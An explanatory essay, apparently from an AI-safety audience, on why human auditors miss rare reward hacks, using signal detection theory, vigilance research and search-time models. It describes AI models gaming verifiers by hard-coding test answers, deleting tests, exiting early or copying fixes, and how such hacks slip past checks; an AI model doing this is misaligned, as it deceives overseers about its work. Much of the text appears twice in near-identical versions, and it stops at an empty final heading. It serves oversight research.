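# How rarity and long review sessions affect human audits for reward hacking

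## Reward hacks, human audits and two ways of missing rare things

Reward hacking happens when an AI model in training earns a high score without doing the task that the score is meant to measure. It occurs in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. One safeguard is for people to read some of the model's outputs and look for cheating. The reading is slow and most outputs are clean, so the job is much like screening scans for cancer or watching luggage X-rays. Psychologists have studied jobs of this kind since the 1940s. They have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and also as a session goes on. These are separate effects, although a long day of reading mostly clean outputs can produce both.

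### Training with an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces several responses to a prompt, such as a programming problem. An automatic verifier, which may be a set of tests, a grader model or a rule, then accepts or rejects each response. In the simplest version, an accepted response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more probable. The quality of a response affects training only through the verifier's decision.

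Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in a given month of a given year, and the verifier runs four tests: February 2023, February 2024, April 2021 and December 1999. The model has seen the tests and submits this:

```python
def days_in_month(month, year):
    known = {(2, 2023): 28, (2, 2024): 29, (4, 2021): 30, (12, 1999): 31}
    return known.get((month, year), 31)
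```

All four tests pass and the response earns the full reward, but the function returns 31 for June. This is a reward hack, an output that earns reward in training without doing the intended task. Special-casing the test inputs is common enough that *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists it among the known hacks, along with deleting the tests and making the program exit early with a success status. Designers of training tasks try to block it. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) use official test suites whose expected outputs are public, so the grader also runs altered versions of those tests, with answers the model has never seen.

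Other hacks leave no trace in the finished code. Test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the code, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out, so they don't reflect how the model produced it. A model that copies the official fix from the project's version history may submit a correct patch. A reviewer would have to read the transcript of the model's actions, not just the patch, to find the hack.

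### Why people read the outputs, and what a missed hack does

The score does not reveal any of this, because it goes up when a model games it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this point for the complete log of a training run, which includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. The proof compares a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some are hacks but the verifier gives the same verdicts. Training unfolds in the same way in both cases and the logs have the same distribution, so any alarm that uses only the log must go off equally often whether or not there are hacks. The proof covers only monitors that have no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Human auditors are useful because they can have such information, such as how many days there are in June.

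In an audit, a human auditor looks for hacks that the verifier let through. The auditor reads only a sample of outputs because there are far too many to read them all. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers ran an audit round every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments. Automatic searches for suspicious patterns did most of the checking. The team looked most closely at the three best-scoring sessions in each environment, rebuilding what the model had submitted and examining what it did. That is at most 441 sessions a round, or between 0.4% and 4.4% of the total.

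Some developers use another model to do part of the reading. In the training run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model judge examined every submission that passed the tests, and submissions it classed as hacks received zero reward. But human experts and model judges can both fail, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives as a reason for building environments in which a program can detect the hacks.

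When an auditor catches a hack, the developers can take the reward away or repair the tests so that the trick stops working. When the auditor misses it, the reward stands and training keeps making the hack more likely. How strongly training does this depends on how the model's other responses to the same prompt score. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), the model answers each prompt several times, and training reinforces a response according to its "advantage", which is how far its reward is above the group's average, relative to the spread. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the advantage. If only the hack passes out of 16 responses, its advantage is 3.75. If seven other responses also pass, it drops to about 0.97. A missed hack therefore does the most damage on problems that the model cannot yet solve properly,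 where a rare success is also most welcome and perhaps least likely to arouse suspicion.

Not every missed hack takes over a training run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, describes a case in which leaky tests inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems. In another case, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance then collapsed. The number of prompts a hack works on seems to matter. In the experiments of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training suppressed wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only a few prompts and amplified those it accepted on many. By that standard, a single hard-coded calendar is probably harmless, but a general habit of looking up the tests and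 copying out the answers is not. Auditors need to notice such a habit while examples of it are still rare.

### Counting what an auditor gets right and wrong

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are hacks. The results below are invented, but an audit could easily produce similar ones.

| | Auditor reports a hack | Auditor passes it as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is a hack | 6 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 10 |
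| Output is clean | 20 (false alarms) | 970 (correct passes) | 990 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a target, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The hit rate is the share of real hacks that the auditor reports, 60%, and the miss rate is the rest, 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean outputs that the auditor reports as hacks, 20 in 990, or about 2%.

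The auditor was right about 976 of the 1,000 outputs. Someone who passed everything without reading it would have been right about 990, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of an audit. Although the false-alarm rate was only 2%, 20 of the 26 reports were wrong. The team running the audit doesn't see this table, only the 26 reports, which it checks and finds six to be correct. The four missed hacks are among the 974 outputs that nobody will look at again, so unless the team corrects for them, it will estimate the hack rate at 0.6% instead of 1%.

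Prevalence depends on which outputs the auditor reads as well as on the model. If a run produces 10,000 outputs, the verifier accepts half, and 50 of the accepted ones are hacks, then prevalence is 0.5% for an auditor who reads from the whole run and 1% for one who reads only accepted outputs. Hack rates in training also vary widely; Li and colleagues started their experiments from models that were already hacking in about a quarter of their outputs. Researchers who study detection often raise prevalence on purpose by using an enriched sample, in which targets are more common than in the stream it came from. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), three software engineers reviewed coding transcripts that a model had written for the study. Of the 517 transcripts in the finished set, 268 contain hacks. The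 engineers agreed with one another fairly well, but reviewing a set in which about half the transcripts contain hacks is a different task from reviewing one in which 1% do.

### Telling hacks apart, and being ready to say so

Two auditors can have the same hit rate for different reasons. Psychologists separate these reasons with signal detection theory, which assumes that a reviewer must infer from noisy evidence whether a solution is a hack or clean. For example, an honest solution to the calendar problem may well contain a table of month lengths, which at a glance looks rather like the cheat.

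Suppose we plot outputs by how suspicious they look to the auditor, with suspicion increasing to the right. The clean outputs form a bell-shaped hump towards the left, and the hacks form a hump further to the right. The humps overlap because some clean code looks odd and some hacks look tidy. The auditor's threshold is a vertical line somewhere on this plot. The auditor reports everything to the right of it and passes everything to the left.

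Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two humps relative to their width. It measures how well the auditor can tell hacks from clean outputs, regardless of how readily they report hacks. The criterion, written c, is the position of the vertical line, which sets how much evidence the auditor needs before reporting a hack. Moving the line to the right makes the criterion more conservative, so the auditor misses more hacks but raises fewer false alarms. People shift the line according to the consequences of each kind of error, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. An auditor who has to argue for an hour with the engineer who built the task after every false alarm will probably learn not to report doubtful cases.

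The picture became widely used in this field after the psychologist Donald Broadbent explained it at a blackboard during a symposium in 1961. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts the exchange. Another participant had found that with practice people detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms, and expected Broadbent to say that their criteria had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed, because a stricter criterion lowers hits and false alarms together. If hits go up while false alarms go down, the humps must have moved apart.

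Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", but in medicine that word usually means the hit rate, as Wolfe (2016) warns in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Two papers about the same mammograms can therefore use "sensitivity" for different quantities. "Discriminability" avoids this confusion.

### Rarity and time on task

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in miss rate when targets become rare. In one artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses increased fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that specialists missed far more cancers in everyday screening than when they searched for the same cancers in a set where half the cases were positive. The main cause appears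 to be a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined the results of 29 publications and found that people become much less willing to report a target when targets are rare, with no consistent change in how well they can tell targets from the rest.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection during continuous watching or reviewing. Norman Mackworth first measured it in the laboratory in 1948 and found a reliable drop after the first half hour. A half-hour rest, feedback on how people were doing, or even a telephone call could restore performance, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

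A hypothetical auditor misses hacks on two days for different reasons. On Monday, she reads outputs for half an hour from a run in which one in a hundred is a hack. She has already read thousands of outputs from this run and found almost no hacks, and she misses one in the fifth minute. She is still fresh, so time on task can't be the reason. On Tuesday, she reads for four hours without a break from a sample enriched so that half the outputs are hacks. She catches nearly all the hacks in the first hour and noticeably fewer in the last. Rarity can't explain this decline, because hacks were as common at the end as at the beginning.

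Experimenters have tried to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of long sessions. One method is to mix a common target and a rare target in the same session, so that the observer is equally alert for both. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that observers in such studies were generally still more likely to miss the rare target. Klein and Feltmate cite a review by Michael Posner, who noted that when items arrive quickly, performance declines over time by a similar amount whether targets are frequent or infrequent.

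A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate also describe, varied both target frequency and time on task. Every two seconds people saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. This happened on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the condition. Hits and false alarms both increased as targets became more common, which means that the criterion became more lenient. (Klein and Feltmate describe that shift the other way round, which doesn't fit the hits and false alarms they report.) Over the session, hits and false alarms both tended to fall while d′ held steady. The criterion therefore tightened slightly with time, and it tightened more when targets were rare. The effects of rarity and time are separable, but they were not strictly additive in this experiment, so an auditor who reads for hours at 1% prevalence may experience somewhat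 more than the sum of the two.

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether time on task also lowers discriminability (d′). A falling hit rate cannot settle the question, because either a stricter criterion or a lower d′ would produce one. The false-alarm rate should distinguish the two, since it falls with a stricter criterion and rises with a lower d′. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that this test fails when false alarms are close to zero from the start, as they would be for an audit team whose members hardly ever report a clean output.

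In classic vigilance experiments the signal is brief, and an observer who looks away misses it. Wolfe notes that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, and the same is true of code and transcripts. The auditor of a long transcript must therefore also decide how long to search before calling it clean, which researchers call the quitting threshold. An auditor can also miss a reward hack by stopping before reaching the relevant line.

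### Two questions for hack audits

No published study seems to have measured how often human auditors miss reward hacks when the hacks appear as often as they do in training. The evidence comes from studies of X-ray reading, watching for flashing lights, factory inspection and, more recently, code review. How much of it applies to auditing model outputs depends on how similar the work is. I expect the direction of the effects to carry over better than their size.

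## Reward hacks, human audits and two ways of missing rare things

Reward hacking happens when an AI model in training earns a high score without doing the task that the score stands for. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. One safeguard is for people to read some of the model's outputs and look for cheating. The reading is slow and most outputs are clean, so the work is much like that of a radiologist screening for cancer or an officer watching luggage X-rays. Psychologists have studied such jobs since the 1940s and found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that people miss more of them as a session goes on. These effects are separate, but a long day of reading mostly clean outputs can produce both.

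### Training with an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and produces several responses. An automatic verifier, which can be a set of tests, a grader model or a rule, accepts or rejects each one. In the simplest version, an accepted response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Training then makes responses like the accepted ones more probable. A response's quality affects training only through the verifier's decision.

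Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in a given month of a given year, and the verifier runs four tests: February 2023, February 2024, April 2021 and December 1999. The model has seen the tests and submits this:

```python
def days_in_month(month, year):
    known = {(2, 2023): 28, (2, 2024): 29, (4, 2021): 30, (12, 1999): 31}
    return known.get((month, year), 31)
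```

The response passes all four tests and earns the full reward, but its function returns 31 for June. This is a reward hack, an output that earns reward in training without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists this trick, special-casing the test inputs, among the known hacks, along with deleting the tests and making the program exit early with a success status. Designers of training tasks try to block special-casing. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), some tasks use official test suites whose expected outputs are public, so the grader also runs altered versions of those tests, with answers the model has never seen.

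Other hacks leave no trace in the finished code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the code, not on how the model produced it. A model that copies the official fix from the project's version history may submit a correct patch, so an auditor would have to read the transcript of the model's actions to detect the hack.

### Why people read the outputs, and what a missed hack does

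The score doesn't reveal reward hacks, because it goes up when a model games it. This is one reason *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives for reading what models do as well as tracking the numbers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a similar limit for the complete log of a training run, including every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. They compare a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some accepted responses are hacks. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training unfolds in the same way and the logs have the same distribution. Any alarm that uses only the log must therefore go off equally often whether or not there are hacks. The proof covers only monitors that have no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Human audits can help because people do have such information, such as how many days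 there are in June.

In an audit, a person (the auditor) reads a sample of outputs to find hacks that the verifier let through, because there are far too many outputs to read them all. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audit rounds every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments. Most of the checking consisted of automatic searches for suspicious patterns. In the closest check, the team rebuilt what the model had submitted and examined what it did, but only for the three best-scoring sessions in each environment. That is at most 441 sessions a round, or about 0.4% to 4.4% of the total.

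Some developers use another model for part of the review. In the training run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model judge examined the submissions that passed the tests, and those it classed as successful hacks received zero reward. But human experts and model judges can both fail, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives this as a reason to build environments where a program can detect the hacks with certainty.

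When an auditor catches a hack, the developers can take the reward away or repair the tests so that the hack no longer works. When the auditor misses it, the reward stands and training continues to make the hack more likely. The strength of this effect depends on how the model's other attempts at the same problem scored. In the algorithm GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), the model answers each prompt several times, and training reinforces a response according to its "advantage", which is how far its reward is above the group's average, relative to the spread of the group's rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the advantage. If the hack is the only one of 16 responses that passes, its advantage is 3.75. If seven other responses also pass, it drops to about 0.97. Training therefore reinforces a missed hack most strongly on problems that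 the model cannot yet solve properly.

Not every missed hack takes over a training run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, describes a case in which leaky tests inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on fresh problems. In another case, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance then collapsed. The number of prompts a hack works on seems to matter. In the experiments of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training suppressed wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only a few prompts and amplified those it accepted on many. By that standard, a single hard-coded calendar is probably harmless, but a general habit of looking up the tests and copying out the answers is not. The auditor's job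 is to notice that habit while examples of it are still scarce.

### Counting what an auditor gets right and wrong

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are hacks. The results below are invented.

| | Auditor reports a hack | Auditor passes it as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is a hack | 6 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Output is clean | 20 (false alarms) | 970 (correct passes) | 990 |
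| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a target (here 10 in 1,000, or 1%). The hit rate is the share of real hacks that the auditor reports (60%), and the miss rate is the share the auditor misses (40%). The false-alarm rate is the share of clean outputs that the auditor reports as hacks (20 in 990, or about 2%).

The auditor was right about 976 of the 1,000 outputs. Someone who passed everything would have been right about 990, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of an audit. Although the false-alarm rate was only 2%, 20 of the 26 reports were wrong. The team running the audit doesn't see this table. It checks the 26 reports and confirms six, but the four missed hacks are among the 974 outputs that nobody will look at again. Unless someone corrects for these misses, the estimated hack rate will be 0.6% when it is really 1%.

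Prevalence depends on which outputs the auditor reads as well as on the model. If a run produces 10,000 outputs, the verifier accepts half, and 50 of the accepted ones are hacks, then prevalence is 0.5% for an auditor who reads from the whole run and 1% for one who reads only accepted outputs. Hack rates in training also vary widely. Li and colleagues started their experiments from models that were already hacking in about a quarter of their outputs. Researchers studying detection often raise prevalence on purpose by using an enriched sample, in which targets are more common than in the stream it came from. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had three software engineers review coding transcripts that a model had written for the purpose. Of the 517 transcripts in the finished set, 268 contain hacks, which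 is just over half. The engineers agreed with one another fairly well, but reviewing transcripts when about half contain hacks is a different job from reviewing them when one in a hundred does.

### Telling hacks apart, and being ready to report them

Two auditors can have the same hit rate for different reasons, which psychologists separate using signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a reviewer has to infer from noisy evidence whether a solution is a hack. For example, an honest solution to the calendar problem may well contain a table of month lengths, which at a glance looks rather like the cheat.

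Every output can be placed on a horizontal line according to how suspicious it looks to the auditor, from not at all suspicious on the left to extremely suspicious on the right. The clean outputs form a bell-shaped hump towards the left, and the hacks form another further to the right. The humps overlap because some clean code looks odd and some hacks look tidy. A vertical line drawn somewhere across the picture represents the auditor's threshold. The auditor reports everything to the right of it and passes everything to the left.

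Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two humps relative to their width. It measures how well the auditor can tell hacks from clean outputs, regardless of how readily they report them. The criterion, or c, is the position of the vertical line, which marks how much evidence the auditor needs before reporting a hack. Moving the line to the right makes the criterion more conservative, so the auditor misses more hacks but raises fewer false alarms. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can shift the line to suit the payoffs for each outcome. If every false alarm leads to an hour's argument with the engineer who built the task, an auditor will probably learn not to report doubtful cases.

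*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts an exchange at a 1961 symposium, where the psychologist Donald Broadbent drew this picture on a blackboard. A participant had found that with practice people detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms, and supposed that Broadbent would attribute this to stricter criteria. Broadbent disagreed, because a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. If hits rise while false alarms fall, the humps must have moved apart.

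Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", but Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, warns that in medicine the word usually means the hit rate. Calling d′ "discriminability" avoids this confusion, which can arise even between two papers about the same mammograms.

### Rarity and time on task

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in miss rate when targets become rare. In one artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate increased four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* that specialists missed far more cancers in everyday screening than when they searched for the same cancers in a set where half the cases were positive. The main cause appears to be a change in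 the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found that people need much more evidence when targets are rare, with no consistent change in how well they can tell targets from the rest.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection over a period of continuous watching or reviewing. Norman Mackworth measured it in the laboratory in the 1940s and found a robust drop after the first half hour. A half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the drop, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

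Suppose an auditor reviews outputs on two days. On Monday she reads for half an hour from a run in which one output in a hundred is a hack. She has already read thousands of outputs from this run and found almost no hacks, and when one comes up in the fifth minute, she misses it. She is still fresh, so time on task can't explain the miss. On Tuesday she reads for four hours without a break from an enriched sample in which half the outputs are hacks. She catches nearly all the hacks in the first hour and noticeably fewer in the last. Rarity can't explain this decline, because hacks are as common at the end as at the beginning.

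Experimenters have tried to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of long sessions. One method is to mix a common target and a rare target in the same session, so that the observer is equally alert for both. According to *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, studies that did this generally still found more misses for the rare target. Conversely, Klein and Feltmate cite a chapter by Michael Posner, who noted that when items arrive quickly, performance declines over time by a similar amount whether targets are frequent or infrequent.

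In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate also describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how rare targets were and tracked performance over time. Observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. This happened on 2% of trials in some conditions and on up to 36% in others. Hits and false alarms both increased as targets became more common, which means that the criterion became more lenient. (Klein and Feltmate describe that shift the other way round, which doesn't fit the hits and false alarms they report.) Over the session, hits and false alarms both tended to fall while d′ held steady, so the criterion tightened slightly, and it tightened more when targets were rare. The effects of rarity and time are therefore separable, but they can also strengthen each other, and an auditor who reads for hours at 1% prevalence may do somewhat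 worse than either effect alone would suggest.

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether time on task also lowers discriminability (d′). A falling hit rate cannot settle the question, because either a stricter criterion or a lower d′ would produce one. The false-alarm rate should help, since a stricter criterion lowers it and a lower d′ raises it. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that this test fails when false alarms are close to zero from the start. An audit team that hardly ever flags a clean output as a reward hack would have this problem.

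Audits also differ from the classic vigilance experiments, where the signal appears briefly and an observer who looks away misses it. Wolfe notes that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, and the same is true of code and transcripts. The auditor of a long transcript must therefore also decide how long to search before calling it clean, which researchers call the quitting threshold. An auditor who stops too early may miss a reward hack because they never reached the relevant line.

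### Two questions for hack audits

These findings come mostly from people looking at pictures, lights and luggage, and it is uncertain how well they apply to code. No published study seems to have measured how often human auditors miss reward hacks when the hacks are as frequent as they are in actual training. The direction of the effects seems more likely to carry over than their size.

A seeded hack is a known hack placed unmarked among the audited items. Seeding might help auditors find more real hacks, because it makes hacks less rare and so gives auditors a reason to relax a criterion for flagging that has become too strict. Or it might only measure how much they miss. If an auditor finds 12 of 20 seeded hacks, the miss rate on seeded hacks is 40%, which estimates the miss rate on real hacks to the extent that the two look alike. Results from other fields give some reason for caution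 about expecting seeding to improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and hard to mitigate, and in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* planted test cases did not improve detection over ordinary double screening.

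## What theory predicts when hacks are rare

An auditor may be right to report fewer doubtful cases when hacks become rare. When 99% of outputs are clean, most of the odd-looking ones are clean too, and each report takes up someone's time. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for reporting, based on how common hacks are and how much weight misses and false alarms are given. That threshold determines the share of hacks that even an ideal auditor would miss.

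### The best threshold for reporting

In the simplest form of the theory, the equal-variance model, the hump of clean outputs and the hump of hacks have the same width. Take that width (the standard deviation) as the unit of suspicion and put zero halfway between the humps. The clean hump then has its centre at −d′/2 and the hack hump at +d′/2. The auditor reports every output whose suspicion is above the criterion c, so

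hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

To find the best c, consider an output with suspicion x. Passing it is costly only if it is a hack, and reporting it is costly only if it is clean. At that level of suspicion there are e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) hacks for every clean output, where p is the prevalence. The auditor should report the output if that ratio, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the cost of a false alarm. This happens when e^(d′x) is greater than

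β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and taking logarithms gives the best criterion, c = ln β / d′.

The table applies these formulas to an auditor with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of reports that are real hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
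| 1% | 20 | 0.80 | 58% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 5% |

The auditor is equally good at telling hacks from clean outputs in all four rows. If missing a hack is as bad as flagging a clean output, the ideal hit rate falls from 84% to about 10% when prevalence drops from 50% to 1%. In 1,000 outputs with 10 hacks, this auditor finds about one hack and makes about 9.5 errors. Passing every output unread would produce 10 errors, so the audit is hardly worth doing if the two kinds of error are equally bad.

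If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the ideal auditor finds 58% of the hacks, and only about 14% of the outputs she reports are hacks. Catching more would add enough false alarms to outweigh the benefit. Her errors on 1,000 outputs are together as bad as about 120 false alarms. Keeping the criterion at zero would catch 84% of the hacks, but the total would rise to about 189, close to the 200 from passing everything.

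Doctors face the same trade-off when they choose the cut-off for a screening test. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program* (2005) works through a case in which a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At 10% prevalence, β is 0.90, and the best cut-off catches 80% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 17%. At 1% prevalence, β rises to 9.9, and the best cut-off has a low detection rate as well as a low false-alarm rate.

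Nobody seems to have measured the cost ratio for reward hacks, and it probably varies widely. A false alarm may take an engineer a few minutes to an hour to clear up, while a missed hack may do no harm or may ruin a training run. A higher d′ helps whatever the ratio is. If the auditor in the third row had a d′ of 3 instead of 2, perhaps because she could run each function on a few fresh inputs, her hit rate would be 83% and her false-alarm rate 2.1%.

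### How real auditors differ from the ideal one

Unlike the ideal auditor, who knows the prevalence, a real one has to guess it from experience. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the criterion depends on observers' expectations, which feedback shapes. When experimenters tell people after each item whether they were right, a long run of confirmed "clean" answers pushes them towards a strict criterion. Without feedback, the shift often disappears, and in some sorting tasks it reverses. An ideal observer who knew the true rate would set the same criterion with or without feedback.

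Auditors also hear about their false alarms but not their misses. Caruso and colleagues cite a simulated mammography task in which the feedback exaggerated the observers' misses, and the observers became too ready to report cancers. Feedback mainly about false alarms should make auditors less ready to report hacks, although nobody appears to have tested this on people reading code.

An auditor who estimates prevalence from her own confirmed catches leaves out the hacks she missed, so her estimate is too low. Suppose the auditor with a d′ of 2 and a 20-to-1 cost ratio starts with the right criterion for 1% prevalence. She catches 58% of the hacks, so confirmed hacks make up 0.58% of what she read. If she takes that as the prevalence and resets her criterion, her hit rate falls to 47%. If she keeps updating this way, it settles at about 39%. These figures are calculated from the model, not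 measured in people. They suggest that teams should correct the hack rate for misses before telling auditors what to expect, using an estimate of the hit rate from, for example, seeded hacks.

### Two thresholds in a search

The signal detection model treats each output as a single impression of suspicion, but a transcript contains many items, and the auditor has to find the suspicious one before she can judge it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects two separate settings, the criterion an observer applies to each item she looks at and the threshold for quitting the search. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes a search under this model as a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether the current object is the target. After each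 "no", the observer either moves on to another object or stops.

The evidence for the second setting came from response times. As targets became rarer, observers needed more evidence to report one and took less time to declare a display clean. The time they took to report a target stayed the same, and so did d′. A model with only one overall criterion could not explain this pattern.

According to *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, people also give up sooner on displays without a target when they have been finding targets quickly. If most of the hacks an auditor catches are blatant, such as a program that exits with a success status on its first line, she may learn to stop reading too soon to find the subtle ones.

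It isn't clear how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from stopping early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study in which 10% of displays contained a target. In 76% of the misses the observer never looked at the target, and in the rest she looked at it and rejected it. Most misses therefore seem to have come from quitting early. But Becker and colleagues also tested displays in which letters drifted continuously across the screen, so observers had no display to quit, and the low-prevalence effect was about as large as with still displays. In a second experiment, people searched the same displays for a common letter and a rare one. Quitting early should have hurt both searches equally, but people still missed the rare letter more often.

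Becker and colleagues think an "activation threshold" may explain this better. On this account, an item gets a closer look only if it resembles the target enough, and the required resemblance rises when targets are rare. An auditor with a high threshold could scroll through a whole transcript without pausing at the line where the model copies the official fix. Making her spend longer on each transcript would then help less than the quitting account implies.

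### How long it pays to read

During the Second World War the US Navy needed to know how long to search for ships and submarines, and the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out a theory of search. In his simplest case, a searcher who has no better idea where the target is has the same chance of finding it in each minute, as long as she has not found it yet. The chance of finding a target that is present within V minutes is then

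1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is 5 minutes, an auditor finds 63% of hacks by reading each transcript for 5 minutes, 86% in 10 minutes and 95% in 15. Each extra minute adds less than the one before. The criterion matters as well. An auditor who reaches the telling lines 63% of the time, and reports what she sees there 58% of the time, catches about 37% of hacks.

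Lijo (2026) uses this law in *Counting the Bandages* to calculate how long a person should spend checking an AI-written draft that may contain a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to an auditor reading a transcript that may contain a hack. Let p be the chance that the transcript contains a hack, R the minutes needed to deal with a hack the auditor finds, and M the minutes people eventually lose to one she misses. If she reads for V minutes, the expected total time is V plus p times the average of R and M, weighted by her chances of finding and missing a hack that is there.

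One more minute of reading raises the chance of finding a hack that is there by about e^(−V/κ)/κ, and each find saves M − R minutes. The auditor should therefore continue as long as

p × (M − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ > 1

The left side is largest at the start, when V is 0. If it is below 1 even then, she shouldn't read the transcript at all. This gives a break-even prevalence of p† = κ/(M − R). Above that prevalence, the best reading time is κ × ln(p/p†).

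In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and M is 10 hours, which gives a break-even prevalence of about 0.85%. If 10% of transcripts contain a hack, the auditor should spend about 12 minutes on each transcript and will find 92% of the hacks. If 1% do, she should spend about 50 seconds on each and will find 15%. If 0.5% do, the prevalence is below break-even and she should not read them.

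In the first two cases, the auditor misses about 8.5 hacks per 1,000 transcripts, out of 100 hacks at 10% prevalence and out of 10 at 1%. Above the break-even point, the ideal auditor spends less time as prevalence falls but misses just as many hacks. The practical ways to reduce the number of misses are to make checking quicker, which lowers κ, or to recognize that a miss is worse than losing ten hours. If a missed hack is as bad as losing 100 hours, the best reading time at 1% prevalence rises to about 12 minutes and the hit rate to 92%.

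In hack audits M is probably large, because transcripts from the same training environment are related. Once an auditor finds a new kind of hack, fixing the tests stops every later copy of it, so the first example is worth far more than the tenth. Lijo's model instead treats each draft as a separate problem. It also leaves out false alarms and assumes that a checker who reaches a mistake always recognizes it. Its exact formula depends on Koopman's law, and when Lijo tried other detection curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate.

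Whatever the shape of the detection curve, a checker who underestimates how common mistakes are will spend less time checking and miss more of them, or at best do no better than one who estimates correctly. Under Koopman's law, with κ at 5 minutes and mistakes in more than about 8.5% of drafts, a checker who underestimates their frequency by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes a draft, but the harm from the extra missed mistakes outweighs the saving, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating their frequency by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes, so a checker who is unsure should assume that mistakes are more common than they seem.

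### A test on an AI reviewer

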